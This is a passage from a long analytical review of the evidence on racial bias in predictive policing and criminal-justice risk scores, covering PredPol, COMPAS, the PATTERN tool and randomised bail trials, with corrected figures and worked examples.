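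Lum answered that victims' reports can be skewed as well, because some communities call the police less often than others. A simulation by Akpinar and colleagues, which Semsar and colleagues summarise, supports this. It generated artificial crimes for Bogotá and removed some according to how often victims in each district report crime. The models then predicted fewer hot spots in districts with low reporting, whatever the true crime rate, so the harm there is too little protection rather than too much policing.

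*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) used real arrests from a randomised trial. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three divisions of the Los Angeles police received a daily map with 20 boxes to patrol in spare time during their shifts. A random draw decided whether an algorithm or a human analyst chose each day's boxes, and the officers did not know which had chosen them. The algorithm targeted burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles.

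The ethnic mix of arrests was about the same on analyst days and algorithm days. In the Southwest division, for example, police arrested 1,887 black people on analyst days and 1,818 on algorithm days. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled when the algorithm chose the boxes, from 102 to 208 in Southwest, but those boxes also had more reported crime. Arrests per reported crime were similar in two divisions and lower in the third.

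Police made few arrests inside the boxes. In Southwest, Black people made up 70% of arrests in the analysts' boxes and 76% in the algorithm's. Chance could easily produce that gap, but the trial could also have missed a modest real difference.

The trial compared the software with human analysts, so it could show only whether the software was worse than existing practice. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the arrests were already biased, and that they had no data on stops and searches. They cite figures showing that the Los Angeles police have about 1.5 million contacts with the public a year, only 1.6% of which are arrests. The trial was also poorly suited to detecting a feedback loop. Days were randomly assigned to the algorithm or the analysts, so any crimes that extra patrols uncovered would have entered the records available to both.

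The Markup (2021), a news organisation that investigates technology, notes that PredPol's founders carried out this research. The randomisation limits how much their involvement could have affected the results, but independent evidence would be more convincing.

### What has happened in use

For *The Disparate Impact of Predictive Policing Software* (2021), The Markup and the news site Gizmodo analysed more than 5.9 million real predictions that PredPol had delivered to dozens of American police agencies. They found persistent racial and income disparities between the neighbourhoods the software targeted and those it did not. But the targeted neighbourhoods may have had more crime, more of their crime on record, or both, and burglary has no equivalent of the drug survey to separate these explanations.

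Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, estimated the effects of patrols directed by PredPol. She studied an unnamed American jurisdiction of over a million people, where in November 2019 PredPol added two kinds of burglary to the crimes it used for prediction. The system kept calculating the patrol boxes based on the original set of crimes but stopped sending them to officers, so Jabri could compare boxes that police had been told to patrol with similar ones that officers were no longer shown.

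Serious property and violent crime was around 30% lower in the patrolled boxes, and she found no sign that it had moved nearby. For these offences the feedback loop should partly correct itself, because patrols reduce the number of crimes that feed later predictions. But calls about gunshots, which PredPol also used as an input, rose by roughly as much as their average level in such boxes. Traffic incidents, which PredPol did not use for prediction, seemed to rise too. So the direction of the feedback depends on the type of crime, and the most worrying inputs are offences that officers find by looking for them.

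In and around the patrolled boxes, arrests for serious violent crime fell among white people, with no comparable fall among black people. Traffic arrests of black people appeared to increase, but the estimate was only marginally significant. Jabri had no direct data on where officers went, and her results come from one place. Still, they are evidence of a racial effect under real conditions, which the Los Angeles trial did not find. The two studies are compatible because Jabri compared patrolled places with unpatrolled ones, while the trial compared software with analysts.

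The benefits of predictive policing are also uncertain. R Street Institute's July 2026 review, *What Works in American Policing, Part 6*, finds that more rigorous tests tend to show smaller effects on crime. RAND's randomised evaluation in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop in property crime. Patrols could well prevent crime in a few small areas without changing the total for a district. But if the overall benefit is close to zero, even a modest extra burden on some racial groups is hard to justify.

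Police use of prediction remains common, at least in Britain. In 2025, Amnesty International UK's *Almost three-quarters of police forces attempt to predict crime by racially profiling* counted at least 33 British forces that had used such tools. Of these, 32 had used predictions about places and 11 about individuals. Amnesty argues that discriminatory data make the systems racist. The count doesn't measure any effect on arrests, which would take a study like Jabri's. Such studies may become harder to do. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025), one speaker expected place-based prediction to become part of general police software, where outsiders would have more trouble isolating its effects.

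Predictions about individuals have a weaker evidence base than patrol maps. Lum and Isaac describe Chicago's "heat list", which was based partly on arrest data and named about 400 people whom police expected to be involved in violence. In 2013 a police commander visited one of them, a 22-year-old black man with no violent record, to warn him not to commit further crimes.

The US Border Patrol now applies a similar idea to drivers. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) reports that the agency's software scans licence-plate records and flags vehicles with "suspicious" travel patterns for officers to pull over. Techdirt's *Predictive policing* cites a September 2026 report by the news site 404 Media that Border Patrol units also analyse Americans' financial activity and pass leads to local police. Neither account measures whether the stops disproportionately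 affect any ethnic group. The programme could still produce selective labels, because officers can find contraband only in the cars they search. If the software learns from those searches, it will get no information about the drivers it never flags.

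## Re-analyses of American court records

Researchers can use court records to compare defendants' actual risk scores with their later arrests. They have done this most often for COMPAS, because ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, published the scores and criminal histories of thousands of Florida defendants online in 2016. Several teams have since analysed the same files and reached opposite conclusions, partly because they define bias differently. Some of their figures are also wrong because the files contain a mistake.

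### How ProPublica tested COMPAS

COMPAS begins with a questionnaire of more than 130 questions, which draws partly on administrative data (Barenstein, 2019, *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*). In Broward County, Florida, most defendants went through it within a day of entering jail. Race is not among the questions. The software converts the answers into three risk scores from 1 to 10, for reoffending, violent reoffending and failure to appear in court. Its developer, Northpointe (now Equivant), calls 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

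*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) opens with two petty thefts. An 18-year-old black woman with a few juvenile misdemeanours had picked up a child's bicycle and scooter, and she received a risk score of 8. A 41-year-old white man who had served five years for armed robbery had shoplifted tools of about the same value, and he received a 3. Two years later she had no new charges, while he was in prison for stealing from a warehouse. Their ages may explain much of the difference in scores, since youth was the strongest predictor of a high score in ProPublica's own analysis.

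Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) present the statistical evidence in a companion article, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. They used a public records request to get the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in the county in 2013 and 2014. They kept only the 11,757 people assessed before trial, because the county uses COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release. Then they looked up later cases on the court clerk's website, matching people by name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 cases, about 4% of the matches were wrong.

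ProPublica counted a person as reoffending if a new offence led to a jail booking within two years, the period used in Northpointe's guide. It excluded traffic tickets and arrests for missing court. Its main comparison covered 7,214 people and treated both medium and high scores as "higher risk". Northpointe's guide gives some support for this choice, saying that supervision agencies are more interested in medium and high scores than in low ones.

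Among defendants who were not arrested again, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who were, it had rated 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk. The violence score had a similar gap in false positives (38% for black defendants and 18% for white defendants), and only 20% of the people it flagged were arrested for a violent offense within two years.

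Larson and colleagues also ran a regression to see whether other characteristics explained the gap. It held constant sex, age band, number of prior offences, whether the charge was a misdemeanor, and whether the person had a new arrest. Black defendants were still 45% more likely than white ones to receive a medium or high score, and 77% more likely to receive one for risk of violence. But the regression used only three age bands, and its few variables only roughly summarise 130 answers, so real differences between the groups could remain.

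### The replies

According to Barenstein, Northpointe's researchers, Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan, responded with figures on how often each label proved wrong. Among defendants whom COMPAS rated higher risk, ProPublica's tables show that 37% of black defendants and 41% of white defendants had no new arrest. By this measure, a higher-risk label was, if anything, slightly more reliable for black defendants. The researchers also criticized ProPublica for not reporting overall accuracy, which was similar for both groups.

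Critics of the ProPublica analysis also pointed to the gap in base rates, which prevents any imperfect tool from equalising both sets of measures.

In a second reply, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp objected that Northpointe had developed the two reoffending scores for people on probation or parole, not for defendants awaiting trial. That is a fair complaint, but mostly against Broward County, which uses the scores for these defendants anyway.

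They also argued that ProPublica should not have collapsed COMPAS's three risk categories into two. When they counted only high scores as a flag, false positive rates fell to 14% for black defendants and 5% for white defendants. This affects fewer people but widens the relative gap, with the rate for black defendants going from about twice the rate for white defendants to nearly three times. Larson and colleagues had reported almost the same result.

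Flores and colleagues were on firmer ground in saying that a difference in average scores does not prove bias. The established standard in educational and psychological testing is essentially calibration, and they applied it to 5,278 black and white defendants:

| COMPAS category | White defendants with a new arrest | Black defendants with a new arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 29% | 35% |
| Medium | 53% | 56% |
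| High | 73% | 75% |

The score ranked people about equally well in both groups, with an AUC of 0.69 for white defendants and 0.70 for black defendants. In a regression that already included the score, adding race barely improved the prediction. The researchers concluded that there was no evidence of racial bias.

The evidence that COMPAS predicts violent arrests equally for black and white defendants is weaker than Flores and colleagues suggest. At the same score, age and sex, black defendants had 24% higher odds of a violent arrest than white defendants. Flores and colleagues treated this difference as insignificant, but the fit statistics in their table imply a p-value of about 0.02. That meets the usual 5% standard, though not the much stricter one they recommend for large samples. If the difference is real, COMPAS slightly underestimated black defendants' risk of a violent arrest, the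 opposite of what *Machine Bias* alleged.

### A mistake in the files

Neither side noticed that ProPublica's files contained too many reoffenders. Barenstein found the error by plotting the dates on which defendants were scored. The data ended on 1 April 2016, so nobody scored after 1 April 2014 had a full two years of follow-up. Of these defendants, ProPublica kept only those who had been arrested again.

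If two people were scored in October 2014 and the police rearrested only one of them in the following year, the rule keeps that one and discards the other. This left 998 such extra reoffenders in the files. Removing them lowers the two-year rate of new arrests from 45.1% to 36.2%.

| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 3,696 | 3,139 | 2,454 | 2,132 |
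| New arrest within two years | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 27.9% | 47.7% | 48.8% |
| Share of flags followed by a new arrest | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |

ProPublica's main finding still holds after the correction. The false positive rates do not change, because they depend only on people without a new arrest, and the correction removes none of them. The false negative rates barely change, because the extra reoffenders had much the same scores as the others.

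After the correction, COMPAS flags look less reliable for both groups on the measures that Northpointe prefers, and the racial difference in reliability grows from about 4 to 6 percentage points. Fewer than half of the white defendants whom COMPAS flagged had a new arrest. Northpointe, Flores and colleagues, and Chouldechova had all used the faulty files, so Chouldechova's base rates of 51% and 39% are too high. The corrected base rates still differ between the groups, so the fairness measures still conflict.

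### Untrained people and a two-variable formula

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, tested whether COMPAS's long questionnaire makes it more accurate. They recruited people online with little or no expertise in criminal justice, gave them short descriptions of Broward County defendants, and asked whether each defendant would reoffend within two years. The participants were about as accurate as COMPAS and no less fair. A simple formula that used only age and number of previous convictions did equally well.

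COMPAS is right about 65% of the time at ProPublica's threshold. That accuracy is easy to match, since a tool that flagged nobody would be right 64% of the time in Barenstein's corrected data. COMPAS still sorts people into groups with clearly different arrest rates, but a court could get similar predictions from a short formula that any defendant could check.

### A causal estimate of the racial gap

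Cofone and Khern-am-nuai tried to isolate the effect of race on COMPAS scores from the effects of characteristics that vary with race, such as age. They used three methods:

- Weighting gives more weight to people who are rare in their racial group and less to people who are common in it. If black defendants are younger on average, young black defendants count for less and young defendants of other races count for more, until the groups have the same age profile.
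- Matching pairs black defendants with similar defendants of other races and discards people who have no good match.
- A causal forest, which is a machine-learning method, splits the data again and again into small groups of similar people and compares scores by race within each group.

All three methods showed a gap. The paper reports that black people's scores are 12% to 19% higher than those of otherwise similar people, but elsewhere it describes the same figures as a gap in recidivism rates.

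The appendices fit neither description. They list the outcome as the COMPAS score from 1 to 10, and they list no variable that records a later arrest. The estimates run from 0.12 to 0.19, which most likely means fractions of a point. The standard errors, at around 0.015, also look right for a ten-point scale and too large for a yes-or-no label in a dataset of 60,789 rows. The gap would then be about 3% to 5% of the average score of 3.6. A difference of a fifth of a point would rarely move anyone from low to medium risk.

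Each method also assumes that the observed variables capture every relevant difference between the groups. The paper mentions criminal history, socioeconomic status and location among its controls, but its appendix lists no variables for prior convictions, current charge, income or address. The listed variables are age, sex, language, marital status, legal and custody status, the agency involved and a few administrative details.

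This omission could account for the whole estimate. Suppose a long criminal record adds 1 point to anyone's score, and that 50% of black defendants and 30% of other defendants of the same age and sex have one. Black defendants would then score 0.2 points higher on average, even though the tool treats identical records the same way. The matching could not reveal this because it does not include criminal records.

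Larson and colleagues controlled for prior offences and still found a racial gap, so missing records are probably not the whole explanation. However, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's methods show a larger gap for marriage than for race, with married people scoring about 0.3 points lower. Marriage may well be correlated with a shorter record or a steadier job, and race could also be correlated with these factors.

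The controls could also hide part of a real gap. They include a recommended supervision level, which presumably depends on the COMPAS scores. If so, comparing people with the same recommended level would remove some of the difference being measured. The finding that black defendants score somewhat higher than others with similar basic characteristics seems solid, but the claim that race causes the difference does not, particularly for a tool that has no question about race.

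### Whether models amplify the gap

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai then trained a logistic regression on the COMPAS data. Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to have a high-risk label in the original data, and 2.66 times as likely in the model's predictions. They conclude that common AI models make bias worse, and that COMPAS itself probably does too.

However, the model learned to predict COMPAS's own labels, not arrests. The experiment therefore measures what happens when one model imitates another, and it cannot show how much COMPAS adds to any bias in police records.

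A yes-or-no model can also widen a racial gap without any racial bias in the labels. Suppose COMPAS rates 60% of young defendants and 20% of older ones as high risk, and that half of black defendants and a quarter of others are young. COMPAS then rates 40% of black defendants and 30% of others as high risk. A model that uses only age and gives each person the more likely label will flag every young defendant and no older one. That is 50% of black defendants and 25% of others, so the ratio between the two groups' rates rises from 1.3 to 2.

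The amplification is still a problem in practice, since an agency that used such a model would flag a more unequal group than the one in the original data. But here it comes from converting probabilities into yes-or-no labels, so an agency could avoid much of it by reporting the probabilities.

### Whether fairness costs accuracy

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's most ambitious claim is that a tool like COMPAS can be made fairer without becoming less accurate in the way that matters. They trained models under two fairness constraints and checked the predictions against two years of arrest records, with Barenstein's correction. One constraint required the model to flag equal shares of black defendants and others, and the other aimed for equal error rates.

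In the appendix, "positive" means a low-risk prediction, whereas it usually means a high-risk one. The table below converts the appendix's counts for 1,244 people to the usual terms. Each pair of figures gives black defendants first and all others second.

| Model | Flagged | False positive rate | False negative rate | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag-rate test, unadjusted | 35% / 13% | 18% / 6% | 41% / 69% | 74% |
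| Flag-rate test, adjusted | 2% / 1% | 1% / 0% | 95% / 96% | 66% |
| Error-rate test, unadjusted | 48% / 22% | 27% / 10% | 24% / 50% | 77% |
| Error-rate test, adjusted | 25% / 10% | 8% / 3% | 51% / 72% | 76% |

The model with equal flag rates achieved them by flagging almost nobody, only 23 people. A court might have good reasons to detain so few people, but it would not need this model to do so, because the model's accuracy of 66% is hardly better than the 65% the court would get by flagging no one.

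The error-rate test is better evidence for the paper's claim. The gap in false positive rates fell from 17 percentage points to 5, while accuracy hardly changed. The adjusted model wrongly flagged 102 fewer people but missed 110 more who went on to have a new arrest. Accuracy weights these errors equally, but whether the change is an improvement depends on whether one considers a needless detention worse than a missed rearrest. The false negative rates remained far apart.

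Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue mainly that a constraint that makes a model worse at predicting arrests might make it better at predicting crime. As evidence that arrests are biased, they cite figures showing that black people make up 29% of drug arrests but only about 12.5% of illegal drug users.

This is possible, but it depends on how biased the arrests are. In the corrected Broward County data, 43% of black defendants and 30% of white defendants had a new arrest. For the true reoffending rates to be equal, an offence by a black defendant would have to be about 1.4 times as likely to lead to an arrest as one by a white defendant. That is plausible for drug possession, but less obviously so for armed robbery. Even if it were true for every type of offence, equal flag rates would correct only the group totals, and a court still would not know which individuals had escaped arrest.

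The paper also cites research by Emily Black and colleagues on "model multiplicity", the finding that a prediction problem almost always has several equally accurate models. Some will have smaller racial gaps than others. This argument requires no assumption about hidden crime, and developers can act on it by looking for the models with smaller gaps before choosing one.

### The federal tools

The federal courts developed the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA) to help probation officers decide how closely to supervise people after release. In *Risk, Race, and Recidivism*, Skeem and Lowenkamp (2016) examined about 34,000 federal offenders. According to Larson and colleagues, black offenders had higher average scores, but Skeem and Lowenkamp did not attribute the difference to bias. Lowenkamp, who also co-wrote the reply to ProPublica, worked for the administrative office of the federal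 courts, so the study was not fully independent.

About 66% of the difference in scores came from criminal history, which Skeem and Lowenkamp did not regard as a proxy for race. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai object that criminal history reflects past policing and so affects the relationship between race and future arrests. Both points can be true. Criminal history can predict arrests equally well for both groups because the same policing produced both the old and the new arrests.

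Federal prisons use a different tool, PATTERN, and the law requires the Justice Department to retest it every year. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) covers 40,293 people who left federal prison in the year ending September 2019. PATTERN has separate versions for men and women, and for general and violent recidivism. General recidivism means a new arrest or a return to federal custody within three years.

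PATTERN predicts fairly well, with AUCs between 0.75 and 0.78 when it uses the last assessment before release. Eligible prisoners who take part in approved programmes can earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days of participation, and those rated minimum or low risk can earn 5 more. A low-risk prisoner whom PATTERN wrongly rates higher could therefore lose about two months of credit in a year.

Among men who did not reoffend within three years, the general version of PATTERN had rated 41% of black men and 19% of white men as medium or high risk. That resembles the COMPAS result. But PATTERN's flags were also less reliable for black men, since 66% of the black men it flagged reoffended, compared with 72% of the white men. Northpointe could defend COMPAS by pointing to the reliability of its flags, but that defence does not work for PATTERN.

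The researchers also compared people with the same score. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more or less likely each group was to reoffend than white people of the same sex. A negative figure means that PATTERN overestimates the group's risk relative to white people, and a positive figure means that PATTERN underestimates it.

| Group | General, men | General, women | Violent, men | Violent, women |
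|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | −6.6 | −7.9 | +4.9 | +1.6 |
| Hispanic | −4.3 | −4.4 | +1.3 | +0.9* |
| Asian | −9.3 | −9.9* | −2.1* | −3.3* |
| Native American | +12.5 | +11.1 | +1.4* | +2.2* |

\* Not statistically significant.

The direction of the bias varies by minority group and by version. The general version overestimates risk for black and Hispanic people and underestimates it for Native Americans, while the violent version underestimates it for black men. The general version's overestimate for black men and women had grown since the previous year's review. The figures for Asian women come from only 96 people.

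The results for women are hard to explain by differences in base rates. Black women had a lower rate of general recidivism than white women (27% versus 34%), yet their false positive rate was slightly higher (13% versus 11%). If PATTERN measured risk equally well in both groups, one would expect the group that reoffends less to have a lower false positive rate.

The Justice Department has changed the cut-offs between risk categories, which reduced the racial impact. In September 2023 the prison service announced a project with the University of California, Berkeley, to build a measure of reconviction that could replace rearrest. The National Institute of Justice thinks using reconviction might reduce some of the differences, although convictions, like arrests, miss offences that police never discover.

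### When the only outcome is rearrest

Even without data on undetected crime, researchers can calculate how biased arrests would have to be to change a conclusion. For COMPAS, a small bias would be enough. In the medium-risk category, 56% of black defendants and 53% of white defendants had a new arrest. If the police were 1.2 times as likely to arrest a black reoffender as a white one, adjusting for that difference would lower the figure for black defendants to 47%, and COMPAS would be overestimating their risk relative to white defendants.

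PATTERN's general version overestimates black people's risk of rearrest. If police arrest black people more readily than others for the same conduct, it overestimates their risk of reoffending by even more. Bias in the arrest records could account for this finding only if police arrested black people less readily.

The finding for violent rearrest is less certain. About 25% of black men were rearrested for a violent offence, roughly 5 percentage points more than white men with the same scores. That difference would disappear if black men were about 25% more likely to be arrested for the same violent offence, but court records cannot be used to determine whether they are. Surveying victims about offenders might help, at least for crimes where the victim saw the offender, but the responses cannot be linked to individual defendants' scores.

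The comparisons also don't account for how judges use the scores. A false positive does no harm if the judge never reads the report, while a small difference in scores could matter a great deal if it moves a defendant across a cutoff that judges follow closely.

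## Experiments and policy changes that show what judges do with scores

Some researchers have studied how judges use scores by comparing decisions before and after a state introduced or changed a score. Others have given judges the score in a randomly chosen half of cases. Judges follow scores only some of the time, so a racial gap in their decisions can grow or shrink for reasons unrelated to the formula.

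### Kentucky's bail reform

Kentucky has scored defendants before trial since 1976, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. A 2011 law made the score a mandatory part of the bail decision. The law also changed the default from money bail to release without payment, although judges could still override that default, according to *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025).

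Megan Stevenson, a law professor, evaluated the law using more than one million criminal cases. The American Judges Association's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2017) reports her finding that bail-setting changed substantially but pretrial release rose only slightly. The changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose.

In a later policy brief, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) put the rise in releases at 4 percentage points, from 63% to 67%. If judges had followed the tool, they estimate, it would have been 37 points. (That would take the rate to 100%, so the figures presumably cover only defendants for whom the law favoured release.)

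The law "benefited white defendants more than Blacks", as Mapping Pretrial Injustice, a project critical of these tools, quotes Stevenson. Yet she found no effect on racial disparities in detention once she accounted for differing regional trends. Both statements can be true if judges in mostly white areas became more lenient than judges elsewhere. In this invented example, every judge treats black and white defendants alike:

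| | White defendants | Black defendants | Released before | Released after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rural county | 900 | 100 | 50% | 70% |
| City | 500 | 500 | 50% | 50% |

Before the reform, judges release half of white defendants and half of black defendants. Afterwards they release 63% of white defendants and 53% of black defendants. An analysis that adjusts for region would find no racial effect here, because region accounts for the gap, but black defendants across the state still gain less from the reform.

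### Unequal overrides

The economist Alex Albright used a policy change in Kentucky to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of the score behind it. Judges already had the scores when, in June 2011, the state began recommending that they not set money bail for defendants who scored below a certain cut-off. Albright could therefore compare defendants on either side of the cut-off, before and after the change.

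The recommendation made lenient bail about 50% more common. Albright attributes the increase to the protection from blame that the recommendation gives judges. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that the decision followed official advice.

In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, Albright (2019) found that judges overrode the lenient recommendation more often for black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores. Some of this difference could have reasons other than race, because judges know things that the score leaves out, such as the details of the alleged offence.

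Judges can create a racial gap that is absent from the scores if they override recommendations more often for one group. Suppose 100 black and 100 white defendants have the same score, and judges release 40 of each group without money bail. The court then starts recommending release for all of them. If judges follow the recommendation for half of the remaining white defendants and a third of the remaining black ones, they will release 70 white and 60 black defendants. Both groups are better off, but there is now a 10-point gap that an audit of the scores alone would miss.

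An official's reason for caution can also affect racial groups unequally without mentioning race. The Intercept (2020) describes Demontez Campbell, whom police arrested for burglary in Hardin County after what he says was a domestic dispute at his own house. He came from Louisville, about an hour's drive away, and the authorities took this as a sign that he might flee. If officials often reason this way, whichever group has more ties outside the county bears more of the burden.

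### Virginia's sentencing scores

Virginia gives judges a risk score when they sentence people for certain felonies. The state introduced the score for non-violent offenders in the early 2000s, hoping to divert the lowest-risk quarter of those bound for prison to other punishments. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied how sentencing changed.

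Defendants with high scores received longer sentences, and those with low scores received shorter ones. These changes roughly cancelled out, so the prison population did not fall, and Stevenson and Doleac found no detectable gain in public safety. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time, according to an earlier version of the paper.

The results were disappointing partly because judges had aims other than preventing crime. They were systematically lenient towards young defendants, whose scores are high because youth predicts reoffending. Courts have long shown young people mercy because they seem less culpable, so these overrides are hardly mistakes, even though they make sentencing worse at preventing crime. They may also reduce the racial effect of the score, because black defendants tend to be younger.

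Stevenson also reported racial disparities in the score and in how judges applied it, according to the abstract of a lecture in the Harvard School of Public Health's *HDSI’s 5th Anniversary Keynote* (2021). These disparities don't show whether the score widened the overall racial gap, since judges may have treated the groups just as unequally before they had it.

### The randomised trial in Dane County

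Researchers who compare decisions before and after a score is introduced can mistake other changes in the courts for the score's effect. Dane County, Wisconsin, avoided this problem by running a randomised trial of the PSA from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure. A court employee numbered cases in the order they came in, and the judge at the first hearing received a printout of the PSA report only if the case number was even.

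The judge then had to choose between cash bail and a signature bond, which requires only a signed promise to return. (The decision-makers were judicial officers called commissioners, but most of the papers call them judges.)

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) gives the final results. The printout moved judges' decisions modestly towards the recommendations. For example, among defendants with a score of 5 out of 6 for new criminal activity, 58% received a signature bond when the judge had no printout and 45% when the judge had one. Most of the defendants in the second group who did not receive a signature bond got bail of $500 or less, or would have paid more anyway.

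These changes had no visible consequences. New criminal activity occurred in 28% of cases with the printout and 27% without it. Danser and colleagues also found no statistically significant differences in missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

They tentatively suggest two explanations. The PSA may predict poorly in Dane County, where people with high scores for missing court missed it only a little more often than people with low scores. Bail may also make little difference. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would behave differently depending on the kind of bail they got, so even a perfect score could have improved outcomes only slightly.

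The absence of a significant racial effect is weaker evidence than it sounds. Imai and colleagues published counts for 1,891 cases from the first year, from which one can work out the share of each group that received a signature bond:

| | Without the printout | With the printout |
|---|---|---|
| White defendants | 76.6% | 75.0% |
| Non-white defendants | 72.7% | 73.7% |
| Gap | 3.9 points | 1.3 points |

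The gap is 2.6 points smaller with the printout, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a narrowing of about 10 points to a widening of about 5. The full trial had more cases and so a smaller margin of error, but it could still have missed a modest effect. The first-year data also contain tentative evidence that the PSA made judges more lenient towards women and stricter towards high-risk men.

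The trial may also understate the PSA's effect because the same judges handled cases with and without the printout. A judge who learns from the printouts which facts count may start to weigh those facts in the other cases too. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate how the design of a trial can change the effect it measures.

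### What would happen without overrides

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used the trial's first-year data to estimate what would have happened if judges had always followed the PSA. They counted cash bail as a false positive if the defendant would not have been arrested after release on a signature bond.

Nobody knows how defendants who got cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond, but the researchers could still compare judges' decisions with and without the printout. Randomisation makes the two groups of defendants alike, so if one group of decisions contains 10 more correct releases, it must also contain 10 fewer unnecessary cash bails. For the PSA on its own, the researchers could only calculate the best and worst results consistent with the data.

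Judges made about as many errors with the PSA printout as without it. The PSA alone would have done worse than the judges because it would have led to more unnecessary cash bail. This difference was particularly clear for non-white defendants, for whom the total error rate would also have been significantly higher. The results for white defendants were ambiguous. Llama 3, an older language model given the same facts about each defendant, was also harsher than the judges.

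In Dane County, overrides seem to have protected non-white defendants, whereas in Kentucky they disadvantaged black defendants. Banning overrides would remove one source of unequal treatment, but also a check on overly harsh recommendations.

### The same score in Utah

In June 2026, a similar trial in four Utah counties produced different results. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 first arrests, 55% of them of non-white people. Whether the judge received a defendant's PSA was random. Judges decided without a hearing, using the charges, a short police statement and any criminal records they looked up.

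The table compares the trials, using the counts from Ben-Michael and colleagues for Dane County. "Release" means release without cash bail.

| | Dane, without PSA | Dane, with PSA | Utah, without PSA | Utah, with PSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSA system recommends release | 64% | 65% | 66% | 64% |
| Judge orders release | 75% | 74% | 18% | 24% |

The PSA's recommendations were about equally lenient in both places, but judges in Utah were far harsher, so the PSA had room to make them more lenient. It increased their leniency by about 5 points, which is much too large a change to be chance. But when the PSA recommended release, Utah judges who saw the recommendation still overrode it 72% of the time.

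Whether this was an improvement depends on how one weighs unnecessary bail against new crime. Imai and colleagues tried many combinations of weights and found that the more harm they assigned to cash bail, the more often decisions made with the PSA rated better than those made without it. Their main results pool all defendants, so they don't show whether the extra releases went equally to each racial group.

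The effect of a score therefore depends heavily on what it replaces. A finding that the PSA is harsher than Wisconsin judges is weak evidence of its effect in a court where judges set cash bail for four defendants in five.

### The case for algorithms

The strongest case for algorithms comes from New York City, where the law required judges to base bail decisions on the risk that a defendant would miss court. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained a machine-learning model on cases from 2008 to 2013 and simulated the effects of replacing the judges with it.

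Using the model could have cut "crime", which here mainly means missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without changing the number of people in jail, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. The gains are large because judges released many people the model rated very risky while jailing others it rated fairly safe.

The obvious objection is that there is no record of how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, which is known as the selective labels problem. Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with this partly by using New York's more or less random assignment of cases to judges. Suppose two judges each get 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, and 18 of them miss court. The strict judge releases 80, and 14 of them miss court. The researchers start with the 90 the lenient judge released and use the model's scores to pick the 10 riskiest to jail. They know how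 all 10 behaved because the lenient judge released them. If 7 of the 10 missed court, jailing them would leave 11 defendants who missed court, compared with 14 for the strict judge, with the same number of people in jail.

The test can't cover defendants whom every judge would jail. The headline figures count some of these defendants as released, so they also depend on assumptions about how those defendants would have behaved.

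The model does not narrow racial gaps by itself. Following its predictions would have produced a jail population that was about 90% black or Hispanic, compared with 89% under the judges. But when the researchers required the model to jail equal shares of each racial group, crime would still have been about 23% lower than under the judges. In this case, equalizing jailing rates gave up little of the reduction in crime. An American court might reject the requirement, though, because it means setting different thresholds for different races.

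Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to imitate the judges, and concluded in an earlier version of the paper that judges respond to "noise" as if it were useful information. Courthouse News reports a similar finding by the economist Ashesh Rambachan, who estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) adds that people are generally bad at reasoning about probabilities, so experience on the bench may not help much. The Virginia evidence calls for some caution, because a researcher who assumes that judges care only about risk can mistake leniency towards the young for a prediction error.

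The New York results don't necessarily conflict with those from Dane County, where judges did better than the PSA, because Kleinberg and colleagues held the jailing rate constant. In Dane County, the PSA recommended cash bail for about 36% of defendants, while judges without the printout ordered it for 25%, so the PSA could be expected to produce more false positives. The New York model also learned from far more information than the nine factors in the PSA.

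### Using judges to measure discrimination

Random assignment can also help measure discrimination by judges or algorithms. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) wanted to compare the release rates of black and white defendants with the same misconduct potential, meaning whether they would miss court or be arrested for a new crime if released.

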